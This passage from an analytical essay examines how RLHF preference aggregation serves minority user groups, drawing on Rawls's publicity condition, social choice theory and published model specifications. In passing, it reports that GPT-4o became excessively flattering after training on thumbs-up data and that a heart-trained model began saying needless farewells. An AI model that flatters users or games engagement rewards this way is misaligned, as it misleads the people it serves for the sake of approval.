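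For language models, a group's share of the data limits how much even the maximin objective can help it. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tested the maximin training method of Chakraborty and colleagues and found that it served a minority worse as the minority's share of the data fell. The minority needed roughly 20% of the data to be served nearly as well as the majority. The method's original experiments worked well with a minority of one in eleven, so the limit probably depends on the task. But a developer who waits until most of a group has left may no longer have enough data to learn what its members want.

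### The people who stay behind

The users who leave first are usually those who can leave most easily. Suppose group B makes up 40% of a developer's users instead of 20%. The average scores for models X, Y and Z are then 6.4, 6.8 and 6, so the average objective picks Y, which gives B's members a satisfaction of 5. As in the earlier example, a rival offers them 7, but switching reduces that by 1 point for half of them and by 5 for the other half.

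The first half switch and get 6. The second half would get only 2 by switching, so they stay. B now makes up a quarter of the remaining users, and the averages become 7.75 for X, 7.25 for Y and 6 for Z, so the developer releases X after the next round of training. The members of B who stayed had a model they could accept, but now they get 1, or 2 if they switch. Each person who left gained 1 point, and each person who stayed lost at least 3.

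The strains of commitment therefore depend on what other people do as well as on a user's own alternatives. The developer would not have released X if it had set a floor of 4, or if it had kept B's weight fixed at 40%, its original share of the population.

### Several providers

Hashimoto and colleagues don't follow users after they leave. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) studies what happens when those users go to other providers that are also retraining their models. Each group of users gradually shifts its use towards the providers that serve it better, and each provider adjusts its model to reduce the average loss of its current users. The providers don't plan ahead or try to win over each other's users.

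The total loss across the market is

$$\sum_i \sum_j \beta_i \, \alpha_{ij} \, R_i(\theta_j),$$

where $\beta_i$ is group $i$'s share of the population, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the fraction of its use that goes to provider $j$, and $R_i(\theta_j)$ is its loss under that provider's model. This total never rises. When users move, they shift towards models with lower losses for them, and when a provider retrains, it lowers the losses of the users it has. Both steps reduce the same sum or leave it unchanged, although the loss of an individual group can rise along the way.

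Two providers can solve the problem in the single-provider example. If one settles at +1 and the other at −1, both groups have zero loss and nobody wants to move. Dean and colleagues prove that stable outcomes generally split the market this way, with each group using one provider. The exceptions are cases in which several providers all serve a group as well as possible, and slight changes in the groups' losses would upset this balance. Under mild assumptions, the outcome with the lowest total loss, the utilitarian optimum, is stable.

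But other outcomes can be stable too, and some are much worse. Suppose 45% of people want a setting of 0, another 45% want 1, and the remaining 10% want 5. Two providers both use the average objective. If the first serves only the group at 0 and the second serves the other two groups, the second will put its model at

$$\frac{0.45 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 5}{0.55} \approx 1.73.$$

Nobody then has a reason to switch to the other provider. Switching would raise the loss from 0.53 to 1 for the group at 1 and from 10.7 to 25 for the group at 5.

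| Group | Loss with models at 0 and 1.73 | Loss with models at 0.5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants 0 (45%) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wants 1 (45%) | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Wants 5 (10%) | 10.71 | 0 |
| Average | 1.31 | 0.23 |

Models at 0.5 and 5 would also be stable, and would leave the smallest group with no loss. A single planner choosing for the whole market would pick them under either the average or the maximin objective. The bad outcome arises because each provider considers only its own users, and more than four-fifths of the second provider's users want 1. Which outcome the market reaches depends on where it starts.

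The second provider could escape by using the maximin objective on its own users. It would move its model to 3, halfway between its two groups, giving each a loss of 4. The group at 1 would then leave for the first provider, whose model would move to 0.5. The second provider could then give its remaining users, the smallest group, exactly what they want. But its market share would fall from 55% to 10%, so a company would rarely choose this.

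The smallest group would also do better if it wanted something more extreme, such as 7 instead of 5. It would then pull the second model to about 2.1, and the group at 1 would leave for the first provider, which would suit it slightly better, with the same result. In this example, the smallest group does worst when its preference is far enough from the others' to be badly served but not far enough to drive them away.

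Adding providers generally lowers total loss, but it can leave some groups worse off. Dean and colleagues found both effects in a simulation that started with 50 groups and two providers, then repeatedly split one provider in two and let the market settle. Even the utilitarian optimum can leave a very small group with an extremely high loss, because the group contributes almost nothing to total loss and so has almost no effect on where the models end up.

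When competition splits a market between providers, a group may get excellent service for years, but it also becomes more dependent on its own provider. If the provider at −1 closes, its users will have to move to the model at +1 and suffer a loss of 4, which is worse than the 1.44 they lost when a single provider served everyone with a setting of 0.2.

### Loyal users and copied answers

*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users who don't always choose the provider that serves them best, and discusses language models as one application. With some probability, a user picks her favourite platform regardless of quality, and otherwise she picks the provider with the lowest loss for her. If users choose out of loyalty at least half the time, a provider can become very good for its own followers and arbitrarily bad for everyone else,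 even when one model could serve the whole population well. Narang and colleagues call this the overspecialisation trap. Other users stay away because the provider serves them badly, and without their data it can't learn to serve them better.

One proposed remedy is for a provider to send questions to its rivals' models and train on the answers. In a test with census data, five simple models predicted whether people had jobs. One that had learned only from its own users was right about 60% of the time across the whole population. Training on its rivals' predictions raised this to about 78%, about one percentage point below a model trained on everyone's data. About 50 copied predictions produced most of the gain.

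The theory covers only linear models, and the experiments used linear models and small neural networks. These results show that the remedy can work, but not how well it would work for a chatbot. Developers have trained language models on rivals' answers. Alpaca, for example, learned from the output of an OpenAI model. But copying would not help a group that every model serves badly, because no provider would have better answers to copy. It could also make models more alike, which would leave users with fewer real alternatives.

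*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) describes another simulation, in which a model's share of questions depended on when it became available. Ten simulated users chose among seven language models to answer factual questions and came to favour those that had answered correctly. Qwen3, the most accurate model, received 58% of the questions in the second half of the simulation when it had been available from the start, but 36% when it entered at the halfway point. The exact figures mean little with so few users, and the simulation did not retrain the models. Still, the result suggests that a provider's share of users can be a poor measure of how well it serves them, so a developer who treats that share as a guide to what people want may reinforce an early advantage.

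Real chatbots show signs of specialisation. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 31% of Claude's users were software developers, and Claude had the highest ratings for technical tasks. The survey can't show whether retraining on those users' data caused the pattern, since Anthropic may have set out to build a good coding model.

### What developers retrain on

All of these theories assume that current users supply the training data and that each group of users counts in proportion to its size. Ordinary RLHF does weight groups by their share of the data, but whether that share changes when users leave depends on where the developer gets its preference comparisons.

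Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of retraining on user traffic. It describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the last eight between August 2024 and April 2025. After each release, the team sampled conversations from millions of users. Paid annotators compared possible answers, and their choices trained the main reward model. The team relied less on signals from users, such as whether they continued a conversation or gave an answer a thumbs-up, because these were noisy.

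This is a partial version of the loop that Hashimoto and colleagues describe. When a group leaves, its conversations disappear from the sample, so the model gets less practice on what its members ask about, but the annotators who judge the answers remain the same. Meta also has a reason to keep the sample recent, because training on conversations from the latest version instead of older ones led to a 10.6% increase in a measure of active users' engagement with the model. A departing group loses influence faster when a developer trains on more recent conversations.

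Meta's sampling method could break the loop. The team adjusts the sample so that the shares of regions and languages match either current traffic or preset targets. Matching traffic would reproduce any decline in a group's share, while a fixed target would work like the fixed weights in the example with +1 and −1. Nie and colleagues don't report which groups had targets, but they do describe fixing a problem for Hindi speakers. The model often answered them in English, partly because the reward model scored English answers higher. Extra training data reduced these failures from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult cases. The developers could notice and fix the problem because enough Hindi speakers were still using the model.

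Another Meta project, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used users' reactions more directly by training a reward model to predict when a user would mark an answer with a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of answers. A satisfied person who never uses the heart looks the same in the data as a dissatisfied one, and the people who do use it have influence far out of proportion to their numbers. Giving this reward model substantial weight increased hearts by 28%, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. It also made the model less helpful by the developers' measure, and the model began to say goodbye unnecessarily because users often gave hearts to farewells.

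The same study offers some evidence for the assumption that satisfied users stay. Users' odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher for each rise of ten percentage points in their first-day rate of hearts, and 7% lower for a similar rise in thumbs-down reactions. These are fairly modest correlations, so real users probably react less sharply to a bad answer than users in the worked example do.

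OpenAI has also used reactions from ChatGPT's users in training. *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal, which may have helped make the model excessively flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should reduce flattery, but if OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction only among people who still use ChatGPT, training could favor them even more over those who left. A survey of former users would better show why they left.

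A developer who relies entirely on a fixed pool of paid raters avoids the loop, because the pool doesn't change when users leave. For the same reason, departures can't correct a bad model. If group B supplies a twentieth of the raters, it keeps that weight in training even if all of its users leave.

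## Publicity when the aggregation rule is opaque

The members of group B can object to having a twentieth of the weight in training only if they know about it. Most chatbot users don't know how a developer combined raters' judgements, and the developer may not know exactly either. An unknown aggregation rule fails Rawls's publicity condition even if it treats everyone well.

### What publicity requires

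Rawls includes publicity among five formal conditions on principles of justice. The parties in the original position must assume that everyone will know as much about the principles as if they had really agreed to them. Publicity requires more than everyone understanding and following the same principle, because people could do that without realising that others follow it too.

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls divides publicity into three levels, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises:

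1. Citizens know the principles of justice and appeal to them in political debate.
2. They know, and generally agree on, the beliefs that support those principles, such as beliefs about human nature and how institutions work.
3. The full justification of the principles is public, or at least available to anyone who is interested.

A developer could meet the first level by saying that it chooses the model with the highest average satisfaction. To meet the second, it would have to disclose what it assumes about people, for example that raters' comparisons measure satisfaction, that losses even out over many prompts or that unhappy users can easily switch. To meet the third, it would have to explain why it prefers the average to maximin. A user who accepted the rule could then dispute an assumption behind it, for instance by pointing out that losses on medical answers don't even out.

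Rawls's main reason for the publicity condition is respect. Because institutions shape people's characters and prospects, he thinks free and equal citizens should know the real reasons for those institutions and not need illusions to cooperate. People who know the principles can also take responsibility for their own lives and argue on common ground.

Rawls says that his formal conditions rule out none of the traditional theories, including utilitarianism, so a society could adopt average utility as its public principle. Publicity counts against that principle only indirectly, because the parties have to consider how people will react once they know it.

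### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

A utilitarian might try to avoid a bad reaction to the aggregation rule by not telling people about it. Suppose users who know about the average objective trust the model less, and this lowers everyone's satisfaction by 1 point. The developer in the running example then has three options.

| Announced rule | Model released | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Average objective | X | 7.2 |
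| Average with a floor of 4 | Y | 7.4 |
| Average with a floor of 4 | X | 8.2 |

The third option has the highest average, but under it the developer lies about its rule, which Rawls forbids. On his account, a utilitarian may maximise average utility only if society publicly accepts and follows the principle of utility, and may not raise the average by encouraging people to believe in some other principle.

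The second option is honest, and a utilitarian could choose it because it is better than the first. Rawls replies that the floor would then be the public principle, and that calling the result utilitarian would be a mistake. He takes the same view of the proposal by the philosopher Richard Brandt, who wanted the public moral code that would maximise average utility but didn't think the code had to contain the principle of utility. This part of the dispute is mostly about labels, since Brandt could keep the code and stop calling it utilitarian, but the ban on announcing one rule while using another is a real restriction.

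In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* defended the kind of secrecy that Rawls forbids. Sidgwick observed that advice, teaching and example have consequences of their own. A complicated rule with exceptions might do good if a few careful people follow it but harm if everybody tries to, because some will misjudge the exceptions and others will lose respect for the simpler rule. He inferred that it can be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. He admitted that this was paradoxical, and concluded that utilitarians should keep this doctrine secret too.

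The conclusion is hard for many utilitarians to avoid. *Publicity in morality* notes that under standard act-consequentialism, espousing a principle is judged by its results, like any other act. The philosopher Bernard Williams condemned Sidgwick's position as "Government House utilitarianism", alluding to the residences of colonial governors. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick against Williams and against the ideas of morality held by Rawls and others.

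Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, separates three requirements that people often confuse. The weakest rules out any theory that could require everyone to stop believing in it. A stronger one rules out any theory that could require even some people not to believe in it. Rawls's condition, the strongest, requires a theory that everyone could accept and openly acknowledge to one another. Eggleston argues that even the most plausible version begs the question against utilitarians and is too demanding. It doesn't help to say, as the philosopher Kurt Baier did, that an esoteric morality is a contradiction in terms. One could then ask whether "moral" principles are better than consequentialist ones, which would continue the same dispute in different terms.

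These objections are stronger against publicity as a test for every moral theory than against Rawls's use of it. He applies it to the principles behind institutions that can force people to comply, where being open about the reasons is part of treating people as equals. Someone could agree with Eggleston about private ethics and still think a tax office should explain its rules.

Sidgwick's argument is also a weak defence for a developer. He thought secret exceptions were rarely justified, and he warned that concealment protects wrongdoing from disapproval and damages people's habits of honesty. A company that profits from its model is also a poor judge of when secrecy serves its users. If the secret came out, users could object to the deception as well as the rule.

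### Could people accept the average openly?

A utilitarian who rejects secrecy can argue that people would have good reason to accept the average objective if they knew about it. Freiman (2013), in *Utilitarianism and Public Justification*, considers utilitarianism only as a standard for institutions and asks whether it could be justified to every reasonable citizen. Like every other rule, utilitarianism imposes losses on some people so that others can gain, since a dollar that goes to one person can't go to another.

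Freiman then presents critics with a dilemma. If a rule gives the worst-off absolute priority, it could require everyone else to give up billions of dollars to give each of the worst-off an extra penny. If it gives them less than absolute priority, large enough benefits to others can outweigh the worst-off's losses, just as they can under utilitarianism. Utilitarians also have their own reason to favour the poor, because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

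The dilemma also applies to the average with a floor. A floor of 4 would require raising B's satisfaction from 3.9 to 4 even if every member of A lost 5 points, as long as they stayed above the floor. But a floor at the lowest level people can bear has a justification that an extra penny for the comfortable lacks. Freiman's argument is therefore most damaging to maximin, which may be no easier to justify to everybody than the average is. If he is right, a utilitarian developer can publish its rule and doesn't need Sidgwick's defence of secrecy.

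The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a middle position that some utilitarians take. They agree that laws must be public but see no practical need to publicise the principles behind them, which most people find technical and uninteresting. By the same reasoning, users need to know how a model behaves but not how its developer combined people's preferences. But a user sees only the answers the model gives her. If a member of B keeps getting poor answers, she can't tell whether they come from a fault that the developer will fix or from a rule that will treat her the same way in the next model.

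### Concealed, unstated and technical rules

A user might not know an aggregation rule because the developer hides it, because nobody has worked out what it is, or because she can't follow the explanation. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

A developer that announces a floor but uses the average objective is concealing its rule. This plainly violates publicity, and the developer could fix it by telling the truth. Sidgwick's defence applies here if it applies anywhere.

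Training can also follow a rule that nobody has formulated. Sidgwick's defence of secrecy doesn't apply here, because nobody has weighed its benefits against its harms, and no "enlightened few" know the real principle. The developer can't disclose the rule until somebody has worked it out. Even if it published all its code and data, users and its own staff could still be unable to say whose preferences prevail when people disagree. Conitzer and colleagues similarly describe the pooling of diverse feedback as a "rather intransparent or flawed" way to aggregate preferences.

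Finally, a developer might publish a rule that is too technical for the people it affects. Rawls deals with this under a separate condition, universality, which limits the complexity of principles because everyone must be able to understand them and use them in their own reasoning. The average and maximin objectives pass easily, since each takes one sentence to state. Their implementations may be much harder to follow, but people can understand the principle behind a tax without reading the tax code. The third level of publicity requires only that the details be available to those who want them, so outside experts could check whether the method does what the developer says.

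A simple statement helps users only if it is true, though. Ordinary training on pooled comparisons can make a sincere statement false.

### How pooled comparisons produce an unstated rule

Suppose a model could answer a prompt with $a$ or $b$. Eighty per cent of people prefer $a$ by 1 point, and the other 20% prefer $b$ by 10 points. If everyone's less preferred answer counts as zero, average satisfaction is $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ with $a$ and $0.2 \times 10 = 2.0$ with $b$, so the average objective is higher for $b$.

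The developer doesn't see these numbers, only which answer each rater chooses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference of 1 point leads a rater to choose $a$ about 73.1% of the time. A rater with a 10-point preference for $b$ chooses $a$ only about once in 22,000 comparisons. If every rater judges the pair equally often, the share that $a$ wins is

$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.00005 \approx 0.585.$$

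The reward model scores $a$ about 0.34 points above $b$, although $b$'s average is 1.2 points higher. Collecting more comparisons would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

| Strength of the minority's preference for $b$ | Comparisons won by $a$ | Average satisfaction with $a$ | Average satisfaction with $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.9% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 58.8% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
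| 10 | 58.5% | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 58.5% | 0.8 | 20.0 |

If the minority prefers $b$ by 10 points, $b$ has the higher average once the minority exceeds about 9% of people, but it wins most comparisons only above about 32%. Between those figures, the reward model gives the higher score to the answer with the lower average.

According to Aouad and colleagues, if the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, this kind of training fits a reward model that weights each person's preferences by how unpredictable her choices are. For one comparison in which she picks the first answer with probability $p$, the measure of unpredictability is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for someone equally likely to pick either answer, about 0.20 for a member of the majority in the example and about 0.00005 for a member of the minority. The rule therefore gives people less weight the surer they are, and it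 is hard to imagine a developer adopting that as a principle.

Their proposed remedy uses only the majority's choice in each pair, not the size of the majority. It ranks answers by average satisfaction if people's disagreements are symmetric around the average. In simulations that didn't assume symmetry, it reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% of cases to 8%. It wouldn't help in the example, because the disagreement there is lopsided and $a$ still wins most comparisons.

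### The link to Borda count

With more than two answers, the rule produced by pooling comparisons resembles the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it, and the option with the most points wins. Aouad and colleagues credit the link to a 2023 proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) also identifies RLHF with Borda count when there is no penalty for departing from the original model.

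This is because training adjusts the scores until the number of wins they predict for each answer matches its actual number of wins. If every pair is compared equally often, the answer with the most wins gets the highest score, and its share of wins is its Borda score.

An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much the outcome depends on the aggregation method. In it, 23 voters rank three options, P, Q and R.

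| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 4 | P | R | Q |
| 9 | Q | R | P |
| 4 | R | P | Q |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

Borda count gives R 25 points, Q 24 and P 20, so R wins. Instant runoff eliminates R, which has the fewest first choices, and P then beats Q by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Different majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P. These preferences form a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest majority, P's over Q, and Q wins. All three methods are respectable, yet each picks a different winner from the same votes. A developer who pools comparisons is using something like Borda count without having decided against the other two.

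Borda count also makes the result depend on which options are available. Q beats R by 13 votes to 10 when voters consider only those two, but R wins overall because it does better than Q against P. If the developer had not generated answer P, the reward model would have ranked Q above R. To state its rule fully, the developer would have to say which answers it compared and how often, as well as whose choices it counted.

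### How far training can fall short of the average

Gölz and colleagues measure how far training falls short with a ratio they call distortion, which is the highest achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that training achieves. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the distortion is $2.0/0.8 = 2.5$.

Their results are about worst cases. They measure satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is how strongly differences in satisfaction affect people's choices. The example corresponds to $\beta = 10$, with 10 points as the full scale. Without the penalty for departing from the original model, the worst-case distortion of ordinary RLHF is at least roughly $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and it grows no faster than $\beta^2$.

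No method can do much better than half of that if each rater makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that some populations will always cause a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 5 when $\beta$ is 10. An extreme case shows why. Suppose that about 4.8% of people get 10 points from one particular answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from that answer and 0.1 points from each of the others. The two groups' choices cancel out, so every pair of answers ties. If there are many answers, a developer has to guess, and will almost certainly miss the one with an average of 0.48 and pick one with an average of 0.10.

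Including the usual penalty makes the worst case for RLHF far worse, because distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. If the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently, distortion has no upper limit even when $\beta$ is fixed. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, selects the mix of answers that performs best in head-to-head comparisons against the strongest rival mix. Its worst-case distortion stays at about $\beta/2$ under all these conditions, which is the lowest any method can guarantee from one comparison per rater.

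Real populations may be much less awkward than these, but the results mean that a developer could sincerely announce the average objective, train on pooled comparisons in the standard way and still follow a different rule. The developer could accurately say that the model learns to give answers that win most often against the alternatives the developer happened to sample. Anyone could understand that, so it could meet the first level of publicity. The third level would be harder to meet, because the developer would have to justify ignoring how much people care.

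### What raters do when they know the rule

Publishing a rule lets people exploit it. In the example with 23 voters, Borda count selects R. If two of the nine voters who favour Q falsely rank R, their second choice, last, R's score drops to 23 and P's rises to 22, so Q wins with 24 points.

The average and maximin objectives are vulnerable too if a developer asks people to report their satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. In the running example, the average objective picks X, which gives B's members a 1. If they all reported 0 for X and 10 for Y, the reported averages would be 8.0 for X and 8.4 for Y, and the objective would pick Y. Under maximin, A's members could report 0 for Y and Z. X would then have the highest reported minimum, so maximin would pick X and give A a 10 and B a 1, even though it is meant to protect the worst-served group.

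This gives developers a more specific argument for secrecy than Sidgwick's, since a rule is harder to manipulate when people don't know it. A single contractor among thousands has little influence and little reason to attempt manipulation. The risk is greater when a developer invites the public to take part, because organised groups can agree on what to say. Rawls's parties could expect people in a well-ordered society to report honestly out of a sense of justice, but raters have made no such commitment.

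A developer could instead choose a strategyproof rule, which means that no participant can ever get a better result by misreporting her preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that such a rule works like a menu. Other people's reports determine which model behaviours are available to a participant, and the rule gives her the one she ranks highest in her own report. She gains nothing by lying, because her report can't add anything to the menu.

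A developer could publish either of two simple aggregation methods without giving anyone a reason to lie about their preferences. One holds a separate vote on each prompt, and the other picks a participant at random and follows her preferences. Both also satisfy unanimity, a basic requirement that when everyone wants the same thing, they get it.

Both methods give up information about how strongly people feel. In the example with $a$ and $b$, a vote selects $a$ by 80% to 20%, with an average satisfaction of 0.8. Following a random participant selects $b$ a fifth of the time, so the expected average is

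$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 2.0 = 1.04.$$

That is better than the vote but only about half of the 2.0 that $b$ would provide. Any method that counted the minority's 10 points in full would depend on people not exaggerating.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also describes a compromise by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who study how raters manipulate their comparisons during ordinary training. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes a median, which makes it approximately strategyproof. Someone already on one side of the median gains nothing by exaggerating, because a more extreme position on the same side doesn't move the median. For the same reason, the method can't take full account of strong preferences. If 80% of people are on $a$'s side, the median is too, however much the others care.

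A utilitarian developer therefore faces a trade-off. If it publishes a rule that uses people's reports of how strongly they feel, people have a reason to exaggerate, but a strategyproof rule may lose much of the average satisfaction the developer wanted to maximise. The problem is smaller when the developer has evidence that is hard to distort. For example, a group can't make a model's Hebrew answers less accurate by complaining about them, so a developer can openly set a minimum level of accuracy with less risk of manipulation.

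### Whether the condition binds private developers

Rawls designed publicity for the principles that govern a society's basic structure, and a company is an association within that structure. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he says that public reason, his standard for justifying fundamental political decisions, does not apply to the associations of civil society or to the media. Publicity is a different requirement, but the same contrast is relevant to it. A newspaper doesn't have to tell its readers how it weighs their conflicting tastes, and a company whose chatbot recommends recipes can claim the same freedom. The property and contract laws the company operates under do have to be public.

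Publicity applies when a benefits office uses the company's model to assess claims, because the model is then part of the basic structure. If the company can't say what the aggregation rule is, the office can't tell claimants, so the office fails the publicity condition even if nobody is hiding anything. Gabriel's view of the basic structure would extend the requirement to some private uses, such as decisions about credit and insurance.

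For ordinary products, the case for openness must rest on something weaker than Rawls's publicity condition. A company that defends its rule by saying that dissatisfied users can leave assumes they can compare it with its rivals. Group B's members can avoid switching to a model that treats them as X does only if they know something about how each developer handles disagreement. This supports disclosing the rule and perhaps the main assumptions behind it, but not a full philosophical justification. A developer that describes its rule also has an ordinary duty not to mislead people, whether or not justice required it to say anything.

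A tenant whose landlord screens applications with a chatbot is not a customer, so information that helps users choose a model would do little for her. She needs the reason for the decision in her case and a way to challenge it, and she would probably get neither unless a law required it.

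## What published model specifications disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a model specification, which states how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) developed from a version released in May 2024, and Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that January. Both companies have waived copyright, so anyone may copy or adapt the text. Both documents give considerable guidance on what a model should do when people disagree, but neither explains how training combines raters' judgements.

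OpenAI revises its Spec every few months, and the passages discussed here come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions and the limits of what models can do.

### How the documents handle disagreement

OpenAI avoids many conflicts by letting people choose. It gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules, such as the ban on helping to make weapons of mass destruction, rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules rank next, followed by instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then users' instructions. Guidelines rank lowest, and a model should drop them if the context suggests that the user wants something else. Tone and style are mostly guidelines, so a user can ask for short answers whatever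 other people prefer.

When a user hasn't said what she wants, OpenAI tells its models to assume that her goals resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being". If four-fifths of users belong to group A and the rest to group B, this assumption will probably suit A better. Members of B can easily correct the model if they just want a different tone, but correcting it is harder if they don't know what is missing, such as when a medical answer leaves out a risk that mostly affects people like them.

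On controversial questions, a model should give each significant view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong the evidence for it is. Suppose 80% of people hold one view, 20% hold another, and the evidence is evenly balanced. The minority's view would get about a fifth of the answer, whereas a model trained to give the answer most raters prefer might leave it out. But the instruction doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. A view held by 70% of people in one country and 10% of people worldwide could get most of the answer or very little.

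Other protections don't depend on how many people agree. Models should normally stay neutral on moral questions such as euthanasia, but they should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. A root rule forbids hateful content about protected groups, including those defined by race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people. The model should write the advertisement without that exclusion, but it should comply if the user asks to exclude parents.

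These rules resemble Rawls's basic liberties in that a majority's preferences can't outweigh them. But they protect people only from certain kinds of content, not from bad service. A model could follow the rule against hateful content perfectly and still give Hebrew speakers much less complete answers than it gives English speakers.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's new constitution* explains that a model needs to understand the reasons for its instructions if it is to act well in situations nobody foresaw. A few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, cover the most dangerous requests. On political and moral disputes, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge or civil servant, who has to serve people on every side. By default, Claude should offer balanced information and keep its opinions on contested issues to itself, but it should state the facts plainly where the evidence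 is clear.

The constitution also recommends a thought experiment that is a small aggregation problem. Claude usually can't tell who is writing, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and look for the response that would be best overall. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a household chemical. A full answer would give 999 of them 1 point of benefit each, but the last would use it to injure someone, which counts as 5,000 points of harm. Claude should refuse because the harm exceeds the total benefit of 999 points.

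Unlike a rater's comparison, this calculation deliberately includes third parties. But adding up gains and losses is close to the average objective, and in other cases it could sacrifice a minority of the people who asked. Anthropic offers the exercise as a way to think about risky requests, not as a rule for combining raters' preferences.

### The missing aggregation objective

A member of group B can't learn from either document whose preferences prevail in training when hers conflict with group A's, because neither describes the raters, gives their weights or names an aggregation objective. OpenAI leaves such details out on purpose. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and explains that the training recipe may change while the intended behaviour stays the same.

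The lowest of Rawls's three levels of publicity requires only that people know the principle, and neither document meets it for the aggregation objective. Both do much better on the rules of behaviour.

| Level of publicity | Document | Score for rules of behaviour | Deciding passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know the principles | OpenAI | Met | "important rules and reasons behind our models’ behavior" |
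| | Anthropic | Met | "the final authority on our vision for Claude" |
| People know the beliefs behind them | OpenAI | Partly met | "will be less competitive in an open market" |
| | Anthropic | Partly met | "we expect Claude’s reasoning to draw on human concepts by default" |
| The full justification is available | OpenAI | Partly met | "may not include every detail" |
| | Anthropic | Mostly met | "explain this to them rather than merely specify" |

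The remark about an open market shows why the second level matters. OpenAI gives businesses wide freedom to restrict what its models do for their customers, and it trusts that businesses with overly restrictive rules will lose out to competitors. Because OpenAI has stated this assumption, people can dispute it, for instance by pointing out that an employee whose company chose the product can't switch to a competitor. The Spec doesn't state OpenAI's assumptions about what raters' comparisons measure, so people can't dispute them in the same way.

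Publishing a text doesn't guarantee that people can follow it. OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for human readers, whereas Anthropic writes mainly for Claude and puts precision ahead of accessibility. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) gives the constitution's length as 84 pages. Few users will read all of it, but journalists or researchers can summarise it for them, which is enough for Rawls's third level of publicity.

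The limits on where each document applies are more serious. OpenAI promises transparency about rules and reasons in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it. In one of the Spec's examples, a business instructs the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI answers that users can always turn to its own products for a transparent experience. That works for someone choosing a chatbot, but not for someone whose benefits claim a government office assesses with a customised model. The promise is therefore weakest in cases like this, where Rawls's publicity condition is most clearly binding. Anthropic's constitution has a similar gap, since it covers the company's general-access models and some specialised models don't fully fit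 it.

### Combining the public's views

Developers have also asked the public what the rules should be. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it.

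This project had an explicit rule for adopting a statement. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and here it found two. The researchers then ranked statements by what Polis calls group-aware consensus. Leaving aside a small correction for groups with few votes, the score of a statement $s$ is

$$C(s) = \prod_g P_g(s),$$

where $P_g(s)$ is the share of group $g$'s votes on the statement that agree with it. Suppose 95% of group A and 30% of group B support one statement, while 75% of each group support another. If A is four times as large as B, the first statement has more support overall, 82% against 75%. But its score is only $0.95 \times 0.30 \approx 0.29$, compared with $0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.56$ for the second, so the second ranks higher.

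The rule works like Nash welfare applied to groups instead of individuals. Each group has the same influence whatever its size, and strong opposition from one group is enough to defeat a statement. The idea is easy to understand and the project published it, so the project did better on publicity than either company's current specification.

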